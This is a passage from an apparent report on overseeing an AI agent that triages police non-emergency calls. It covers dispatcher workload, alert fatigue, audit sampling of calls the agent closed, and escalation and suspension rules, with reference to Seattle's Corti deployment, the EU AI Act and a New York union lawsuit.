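Management researchers use the term "span of control" for the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. *Intelligent AI Delegation* applies the idea to AI and argues that organisations need to establish how many agents one person can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. The right number depends on the task and how serious a mistake would be.

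On a telephone line, the number of agents is a poor measure, because one agent can take many calls at once. The workload depends on how many calls it hands over and how long each takes:

Workload = handoffs per hour × minutes per handoff ÷ 60

Suppose the centre with 500 complaint calls a day hands over 30% of them, close to the rate for the stricter setting in the earlier example. That is 150 handoffs a day, or about 6 an hour. At four minutes each, they take about 25 minutes of every hour, a workload of 0.42, so one dispatcher appears to be more than enough.

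But calls don't arrive at regular intervals. If one dispatcher is busy for 42% of the time, then 42% of callers will find the dispatcher busy. The Erlang C formula, which call centres use to plan their staffing, gives the chance of waiting when *c* people share a workload of *a*:

Chance of waiting = *W* ÷ (*W* + 1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*ᶜ⁻¹/(*c* − 1)!)

Here *W* = (*a*ᶜ ÷ *c*!) × *c* ÷ (*c* − *a*). The table below applies the formula to an average hour and to one with three times as many calls.

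| Dispatchers on duty | Chance of waiting in an average hour | Chance of waiting in a busy hour |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 42% | The queue keeps growing |
| **2** | 7% | 48% |
| **3** | 1% | 16% |
| **4** | Less than 1% | 4% |

With two dispatchers in the busy hour, callers who have to wait are held for more than five minutes on average. The centre therefore needs three or four people at its busiest times for work that would take one person less than 30 minutes in an average hour. The formula also assumes that dispatchers do nothing else, so the waits would be longer in Staffordshire, where they also answer 999 calls.

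The number of open cases separately limits what a dispatcher can do. If the agent keeps the other 350 complaints a day and each stays open for two hours, about 29 are open at any time. A dispatcher who took four minutes to read each one would need almost two hours, and most would have closed by then. One person can therefore deal with the cases that a re-check has raised, but cannot meaningfully watch all the open ones.

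### Whether frequent escalations make staff less attentive

Some people object to cautious thresholds because dispatchers who receive many harmless calls may come to expect the next one to be harmless too. Experimental evidence from image searches supports this. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools among other objects, a task resembling baggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

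A small loss of attention among dispatchers could cancel out the benefit of a stricter threshold. In the earlier example with 100,000 calls, the looser setting sends dispatchers 950 serious calls, about one in 11 of those handed over. The stricter setting sends them 990, about one in 32. If dispatchers miss 10% of the serious calls under the looser setting, they recognise 855. If their miss rate rose to 13.6% under the stricter setting, they would still recognise only about 855.

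The effect may be weaker on the telephone than in baggage screening, because callers can insist that something is wrong and call-takers already handle a high share of harmless calls. In Toronto, 57% of calls to 911 were not emergencies. If handoffs were very rare, dispatchers would also get little practice in taking over from the agent. Nobody appears to have measured either effect on staff who receive calls from an AI agent.

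The police service can reduce the risk by separating urgent transfers, such as those in which a caller has reported screaming, from those in which the agent merely has a doubt. The two kinds should sound and look different to dispatchers. Dispatchers would then see serious cases fairly often among the urgent transfers, even if such cases are rare among the others. The service can also place test calls in both queues and record how often dispatchers recognise the danger. If dispatchers miss more test calls after the service makes a threshold stricter, the extra handoffs may be doing more harm than good.

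## Auditing closed cases and changing the scope

When the agent hands a call to a dispatcher, somebody finds out whether it was serious, but usually nobody does when the agent closes the call itself. The police service therefore hears about false alarms every day from the dispatchers who answer them, but has to look for the assaults that the agent recorded as noise.

The Seattle Fire Department can no longer follow some of its 911 medical calls in this way. Since December 2023, software from the Danish company Corti has listened to all 911 medical calls and prompted dispatchers to send some callers to a nurse line in Texas, run by the city's ambulance contractor (Beekman, 2026, *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*). The dispatcher decides whether to follow each prompt. In September 2026, the fire chief, Harold Scoggins, told a council committee that the transferred calls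 "are now out of our system" (Beekman, *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*). The nurses can order an ambulance, but the city does not track how long it takes to arrive. Westside Seattle's *Gun violence “crisis” prompts Public Safety Committee to recommend $418,000 consultant* reports that about 9,000 calls have been diverted.

A lawsuit made one case public. In 2022, dispatchers transferred Pamela Hogan, who was 71, to the nurse line. She waited more than ten hours for an ambulance, despite calling 911 several more times, and was later found dead in her apartment. Her call came before the AI prompts, so it is not evidence against them. But council member Bob Kettle pointed out that the city cannot know whether her wait was unusual.

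### Why workload figures and complaints do not reveal misses

Deployers usually publish the share of calls their agent handles. For example, CISA (2025), the American cybersecurity agency, reports that an AI assistant in Jefferson County, Colorado, processes up to 40% of calls to the administrative line. Two agents can handle the same share of calls but have very different miss rates. In the table below, Agent A is the looser setting from the 100,000-call example, and Agent B is a hypothetical agent that hands over the same number of calls but chooses them badly.

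| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| **Calls handed over** | 10,850 | 10,850 |
| **Escalation rate** | 10.85% | 10.85% |
| **Deflection rate** | 89.15% | 89.15% |
| **Serious calls handed over** | 950 | 500 |
| **Serious calls closed** | 50 | 500 |
| **Miss rate** | 5% | 50% |

Dispatchers could count the serious calls that reached them, but they could not tell from that count how many the agent had missed. If they counted 500 in a year, the agent might have missed another 500 or none.

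Complaints are also a poor guide to how many cases the agent missed, because the neighbour who reported the noise may never learn about the assault and the victim may not know that anyone rang the police. Suppose the police service receives two complaints in a year. The agent missed 50 cases if one missed case in 25 leads to a complaint, and 500 if one in 250 does. The service cannot tell which figure is right without finding the missed cases some other way.

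### How many closed calls to audit

The simplest audit is to choose closed calls at random, listen to each one and search for later reports about the address. If a share *r* of closed calls were serious and the auditors check *n* of them, then:

Chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

Agent A closed 89,150 calls, 50 of them serious, so *r* is about 0.056%. An audit of 300 calls has a 15% chance of finding any of the 50. The other 85% of the time, the auditors will find none and may conclude that the agent is safe.

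If an audit of *n* closed cases finds no problems, we can be 95% confident that the true rate of problems is below about 3 ÷ *n*. The same rule applied to Denver's zero requests for police support.

| Calls audited | Chance of finding at least one of the 50 | Highest plausible rate if the audit is clean | Serious calls this would allow among 89,150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **300** | 15% | 1% | 890 |
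| **1,000** | 43% | 0.3% | 270 |
| **2,000** | 67% | 0.15% | 130 |
| **5,350** | 95% | 0.056% | 50 |

If an audit of 300 calls found no misses, the miss rate could therefore still be close to 50%, since Agent A passed along only 950 serious calls. To rule out more than 50 misses in 89,150 calls, the police service would need to audit about 5,350 calls and find no misses. At ten minutes per call, that would take nearly 900 hours, or about five months of one person's work.

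Even a good agent will often fail that test. An agent that had closed 50 serious calls would pass only one time in 20, and an agent would have to have closed no more than about four serious calls to pass four times in five. The service could let the audit find up to three serious calls and still rule out the same rate, but it would then have to audit nearly 14,000 calls.

These figures assume that the auditors recognise every serious call they check. They will probably miss some, because people often overlook rare items, as happened with the volunteers who searched images for tools. The service can measure how often auditors miss serious calls by mixing in recordings of calls it knows were serious. If the auditors recognise 70% of those, 300 audits provide only as much evidence as 210 perfect ones, and the upper limit rises from 1% to 1.4%.

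The police service should also spread the audit over the year, at about 100 calls a week. According to committee minutes from Onondaga County, New York (2025), staff at the county's 911 centre waited weeks or months for reports on their own calls. An agent with a new fault could close thousands of calls in that time.

### Auditing the riskier closures more heavily

Auditors can find more missed cases with the same effort by concentrating on the calls most likely to be serious. These might include very short calls, late-night calls and calls in which the music was too loud for the caller to hear voices. Suppose 4,150 of the 89,150 closed calls are of these kinds, and they include 40 of the 50 serious calls. Auditing 300 random calls from this group has about a 95% chance of finding at least one serious call, compared with 15% for 300 random calls from all those closed.

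The police service then has to weight the results, because the audited calls are no longer typical:

Estimated serious calls = sum over groups of (serious calls found × calls in group ÷ calls audited in group)

Suppose the auditors check 500 calls from the risky group and 500 of the other 85,000, and find five serious calls in the first sample and none in the second. Each serious call found in the risky group represents about 8.3 calls, so the auditors estimate that about 42 closed calls were serious. Without this weighting, the service would calculate that 0.5% of all closed calls were serious, or about 450.

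The estimate of 42 is uncertain. Finding no serious calls in a sample of 500 ordinary ones is still consistent with a rate of up to 0.6%, which would be 510 of the 85,000. If the auditors had found a single serious call in that sample, the estimate would have risen by 170. Sampling some calls more heavily is good for finding cases to learn from, but the service still needs a large sample of ordinary calls to put an upper limit on the total.

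The agent's own score is a poor way for the police service to define the risky group, because the calls the agent misread with great confidence will be among the ordinary ones. A second model could read every closed call and select suspicious ones for the auditors. Seattle's fire department first used Corti's software in a similar way, to check completed calls, because staff could review only a small percentage of them. But a second model may miss the same signs as the agent, so the auditors must also review a random sample of calls that neither model influenced.

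### Linking closed calls to later records

Software can compare all 89,150 closed calls, rather than a sample, with later 911 calls, ambulance visits and police reports for the same addresses. This can reveal violence that began after the caller hung up. Hospital records can identify more victims, including those who made their own way to an emergency department. These records are harder to match to calls, because a noise complaint rarely names the victim, who may also give the hospital a different address.

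The service can estimate how many of the matches are coincidences by repeating the search for a day without a noise complaint, such as the same day four weeks later. If 180 addresses had an assault report or an ambulance visit within 24 hours of a closed call, and 110 had one during the comparison day, about 70 of the matches are probably connected to the complaint. This estimate could be too low, because a violent household may have reports on both days.

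Linked records don't include violence that nobody reported, so they will make the agent look safer in neighbourhoods where people avoid calling the police. If the service narrowed the agent's scope only where it found many later reports, the agent could keep handling cases in the places where victims don't report violence.

Comparing two sets of records can give a rough estimate of how many serious cases are missing from both. Suppose police reports identify 20 serious cases among the closed calls and ambulance records identify 15, with ten appearing in both. The ambulance records then include half of the cases known to the police. If they also include half of the cases unknown to the police, there were 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30 serious cases, five more than the 25 in the records. But an injury bad enough for an ambulance is also more likely to bring the police, so the overlap is probably too large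 for this calculation and the estimate of 30 too low.

The supplier's contract has to include linking from the start. Seattle's fire department gave up tracking nurse-ordered ambulances when it changed its contractor's terms in 2022, and the contractor signed a new five-year contract in 2025. Scoggins told Beekman that the contractor would have to agree to any change made before that contract expires. EMS1 reports that some other cities have kept response-time standards for such ambulances and automatically upgrade delayed responses.

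### Calling people back

Staff can ring a random sample of callers a day or two later and ask what happened after the call. They can find cases this way that no other service recorded, for example because a neighbour heard screaming at 11:20 and assumed that the police already knew.

Suppose staff ring 1,000 callers, 600 answer and three describe violence, which is 0.5% of those who answered. If none of the other 400 had violence to report, the figure for all 1,000 is 0.3%. If violence was twice as common among the 400, it is 0.7%. Staff can narrow this range by ringing the 400 again at different times.

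Something serious may have happened even if the neighbour heard nothing more, so callbacks usually undercount serious cases, though they can overcount them when a caller mistakes an ordinary argument for an assault. Staff should never ring the address complained about just to gather statistics.

All these methods estimate how many serious calls the agent closed. To get the miss rate, the police service also has to count the serious calls among those the agent handed over, using the same definition and follow-up. If the service counts any violence within 24 hours as serious for closed calls, but only confirmed assaults for calls that reached dispatchers, the rate will be meaningless.

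### Comparing the agent with staff

A miss rate of 5% might be worse than the staff's or much better, since call-takers in the Western Cape missed about half of the urgent patients. The police service can find out only by giving the agent and the staff the same kind of case. If staff receive every call the agent found doubtful, they will have the harder cases and will probably miss more.

A computer could instead assign each eligible noise complaint at random to the agent or a call-taker, much as a computer alternated calls in Garden Grove. The service would then search its records for later violence in both groups. Suppose each group has 50,000 calls, 500 of them serious, and the agent misses 25 of the serious calls while the staff miss 50. If the service finds half of the missed cases, it will count about 12 for the agent and 25 for the staff. A gap that large would arise by chance about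 one time in 25 if the agent and the staff were equally good at spotting serious calls.

If the service gave staff only one call in ten, they would receive about 100 serious calls and miss ten, and five of those misses would show up in the records. One unlucky month could double the number that show up. Splitting calls evenly for a few months is therefore more useful than keeping a small permanent comparison group, although it saves less staff time while it lasts.

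The service should compare which calls staff and the agent each missed, as well as the totals. Staff may recognise frightened callers more often, while the agent may be better at noticing a second complaint about the same address. The service could then divide the work by type of call instead of giving every call to one or the other.

### When to widen the scope

Seattle's fire department came close to justifying a wider scope with a workload figure. Corti said in a news release that the prompts had increased calls sent to the nurse line by 50%, which a department spokesperson later corrected to 32%. The department's medical director, Michael Sayre, had hoped that dispatchers would become more consistent in using the line, but they did not. He still said in 2025 that the next step was to use the software for "higher-acuity calls", meaning those from sicker patients. In May 2026 the department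 had no figures to share on whether callers had fared better or worse. It has since said that the University of Washington is evaluating the programme.

An increase in diverted calls does not show that diverting them was safe. Results for one type of case also may not apply to another. Suppose the police service wants its agent to take parking disputes as well as noise complaints. It should repeat the pre-launch tests with parking disputes, let the agent take 5% of them while a call-taker listens, and audit the closed ones separately. If the agent passes, the service can raise the share in steps.

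The service must choose the size of the audit and the pass mark before it sees any results. Otherwise it could keep auditing until it got the result it wanted. Agent B, which missed half of all serious calls, would still pass about 19% of clean-or-fail audits of 300 calls. If the service ran five such audits and widened the scope after any clean one, Agent B would have a 64% chance of getting the wider scope.

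### When to narrow or suspend it

One closed call in which the caller clearly described violence is reason enough to narrow the agent's scope, because a statistically reliable pattern would emerge only after more people had been harmed.

Counts are still useful for finding a gradual decline. Suppose the 100,000 calls are a year's work and the service uses linked records to find half of the 50 serious calls that the agent closes, or about two a month. By chance, it would find six or more in about one month out of 50, so it is reasonable to suspend the agent when the count reaches six. But if the agent's miss rate doubled, the count would reach six in only about a quarter of months. The service would take four months on average to notice, so it needs other triggers too.

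| What happens | What the police service does |
|---|---|
| **The agent closes a call despite a clear sign of danger** | Staff take that kind of call until someone has found and corrected the cause |
| **Linked records reveal six serious closures in a month** | It suspends the agent from all complaints |
| **The auditors fall a month behind** | It stops widening the scope, and reduces the agent's share of calls until they catch up |
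| **Another service stops supplying outcome records** | It treats the missing outcomes as unknown, not as safe, and audits more calls |
| **The supplier changes the model without notice** | It limits the agent to requests for information until the new version passes the tests |

After an update to the agent, 5,350 clean audits of the old version are little evidence of how the new one will handle the next call, even if the supplier describes the change as minor. The contract should therefore require the supplier to notify the police service of every update and let the service keep the old version while it tests the new one.

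The service can reduce the work of this test by running both versions on the same recordings and reviewing only the calls on which they disagree. If the versions disagree on 300 of 10,000 calls, the auditors can listen to all 300 in about a week. They should start with the calls that the old version handed over and the new one would close. This review can show that the new version is worse, but not that either is safe, because it leaves out serious calls that both would close. The recorded callers were answering the old version's questions, so the new version should begin with a small share of live calls.

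### Whether the EU AI Act covers a non-emergency line

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the suppliers and deployers of "high-risk" systems. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III include evaluating and classifying emergency calls, dispatching police, fire and ambulance services, and setting dispatch priorities. An agent that answers 112, the European emergency number, would clearly qualify as high-risk.

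It is less clear whether the entry covers a non-emergency line. A supplier could argue that a noise complaint to another number is not an emergency call. But the agent has to decide whether each call is really an emergency, and its record may determine how soon a patrol car leaves. The part of the entry about dispatch priorities does not depend on which number the caller rang. The case for exemption would be stronger for an agent that only gave out office hours than for one that closes noise complaints. A deployer should get legal advice on its own system, and would be wise to plan as if the duties applied.

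The duties for Annex III systems begin on 2 December 2027, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). They were originally due to begin on 2 August 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed them (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*). Systems already in use may have longer under a separate grace period. The duty to support staff in learning about AI already applies.

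From that date, deployers of high-risk systems will have to assign competent people to oversee them, monitor how they work and keep their logs for at least six months. If a deployer has reason to think a system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the system and inform the supplier and the authorities. A police service that never audits closed calls would have little chance of discovering such a risk. A service that wants to compare one year with the next should also keep recordings for longer than six months.

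### Public approval in Seattle

The AI Act does not bind police or fire services in the United States, where rules vary by place. Seattle's surveillance ordinance requires a review of technologies that observe or analyse people in ways likely to raise concerns about social justice. The city never assessed the Corti prompts under this ordinance, and the fire department used them for more than two years without telling callers or holding a public review.

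Seattle Fire Department's *2023 Annual Report* mentions "an AI component" that would route calls more quickly. But a resident could not have learned from this that the software was listening to medical calls and suggesting which callers should go to the nurse line.

In 2019, the city technology officer who warned about equity risks also recommended that the department plan to share details with the public. The Daily Chronicle reported that the recommendations apparently led to almost no action. EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026) reports that experts have since called for the city to suspend the software until it completes a public evaluation.

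The department says in its defence that a dispatcher makes every decision. Scoggins repeated this in September, though KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026) reported that he also acknowledged a gap in oversight. Dispatchers do provide a safeguard against bad prompts, particularly since the department does not penalise staff for ignoring them. But dispatchers cannot tell good prompts from bad ones if they never learn what happened to the callers they transferred.

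The city has reviewed a different Corti product more thoroughly. Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) covers a trial of software that transcribes conversations between ambulance crews and patients. Crews tell patients about the software beforehand, let them refuse it, and check the notes. Consent, accuracy and oversight matter at least as much for software that can influence whether an ambulance comes.

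### The union's lawsuit in Onondaga County

The lawsuit in New York concerns whether a county may give this work to an agent. In October 2026, a union representing workers at Onondaga County's 911 centre sued to stop the use of AI to answer certain non-emergency calls there, as Moss (2026) reported in *Dispatchers Union Sues Over AI Handling Some Calls*. The union, the Civil Service Employees Association (CSEA), argues that state law prohibits transferring government employees' work to AI software, according to Police1's *N.Y. dispatcher union sues, alleging AI tool that answers some non-emergency calls* (2026).

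The suit appears to rely on a law that took effect on 19 December 2025. CSEA's *Legislative Victory* (2026) states that the law protects county employees and forbids the transfer of existing duties to AI. The county might dispute this, because the transfer clause in New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the state technology law, the education law* (2025) refers to duties performed by "employees of the state or any agency or public authority thereof".

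The county's plans may help the union. According to the 2025 minutes, staff were transferring callers who needed information to another person, and would transfer them to the AI service instead. Central Current's *Onondaga County begins using AI to translate, transcribe and summarize 911 calls* reports that county officials described a significant staffing shortage and said AI tools could reduce burnout. That article was about transcription and translation, but the same argument could apply to an agent that takes calls.

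If the union's reading is right, the limit on the agent depends on who did the work before, not on how dangerous the work is. A county could not give the agent routine questions about office hours if employees already answered them, even if those calls were safe, but it might still be free to give the agent a riskier task that no employee had ever done. The deployer therefore has to check labour law separately from safety before it buys a system. WCPO reported that officials in Hamilton County, Ohio, put a similar system on hold after a union demanded that the county bargain over it.

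Under the New York bill, as the Assembly printed it, a government agency would also have to assess a tool's accuracy, bias and safety risks before using it, at least every two years after that, and before any material change that could affect its results. The agency would have to publish the assessment and stop using the tool if it produced discriminatory outcomes. These provisions were due to take effect a year after the bill became law, which would be 19 December 2026 unless legislators have since changed them.

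The bill requires a signature from someone responsible for human review who understands the tool and has the authority to overrule it. A police service anywhere could do the same. The head of the service should sign the delegated scope, and the document should state how many serious calls the service expects the agent to close each year, who will look for them and what number will lead to suspension.
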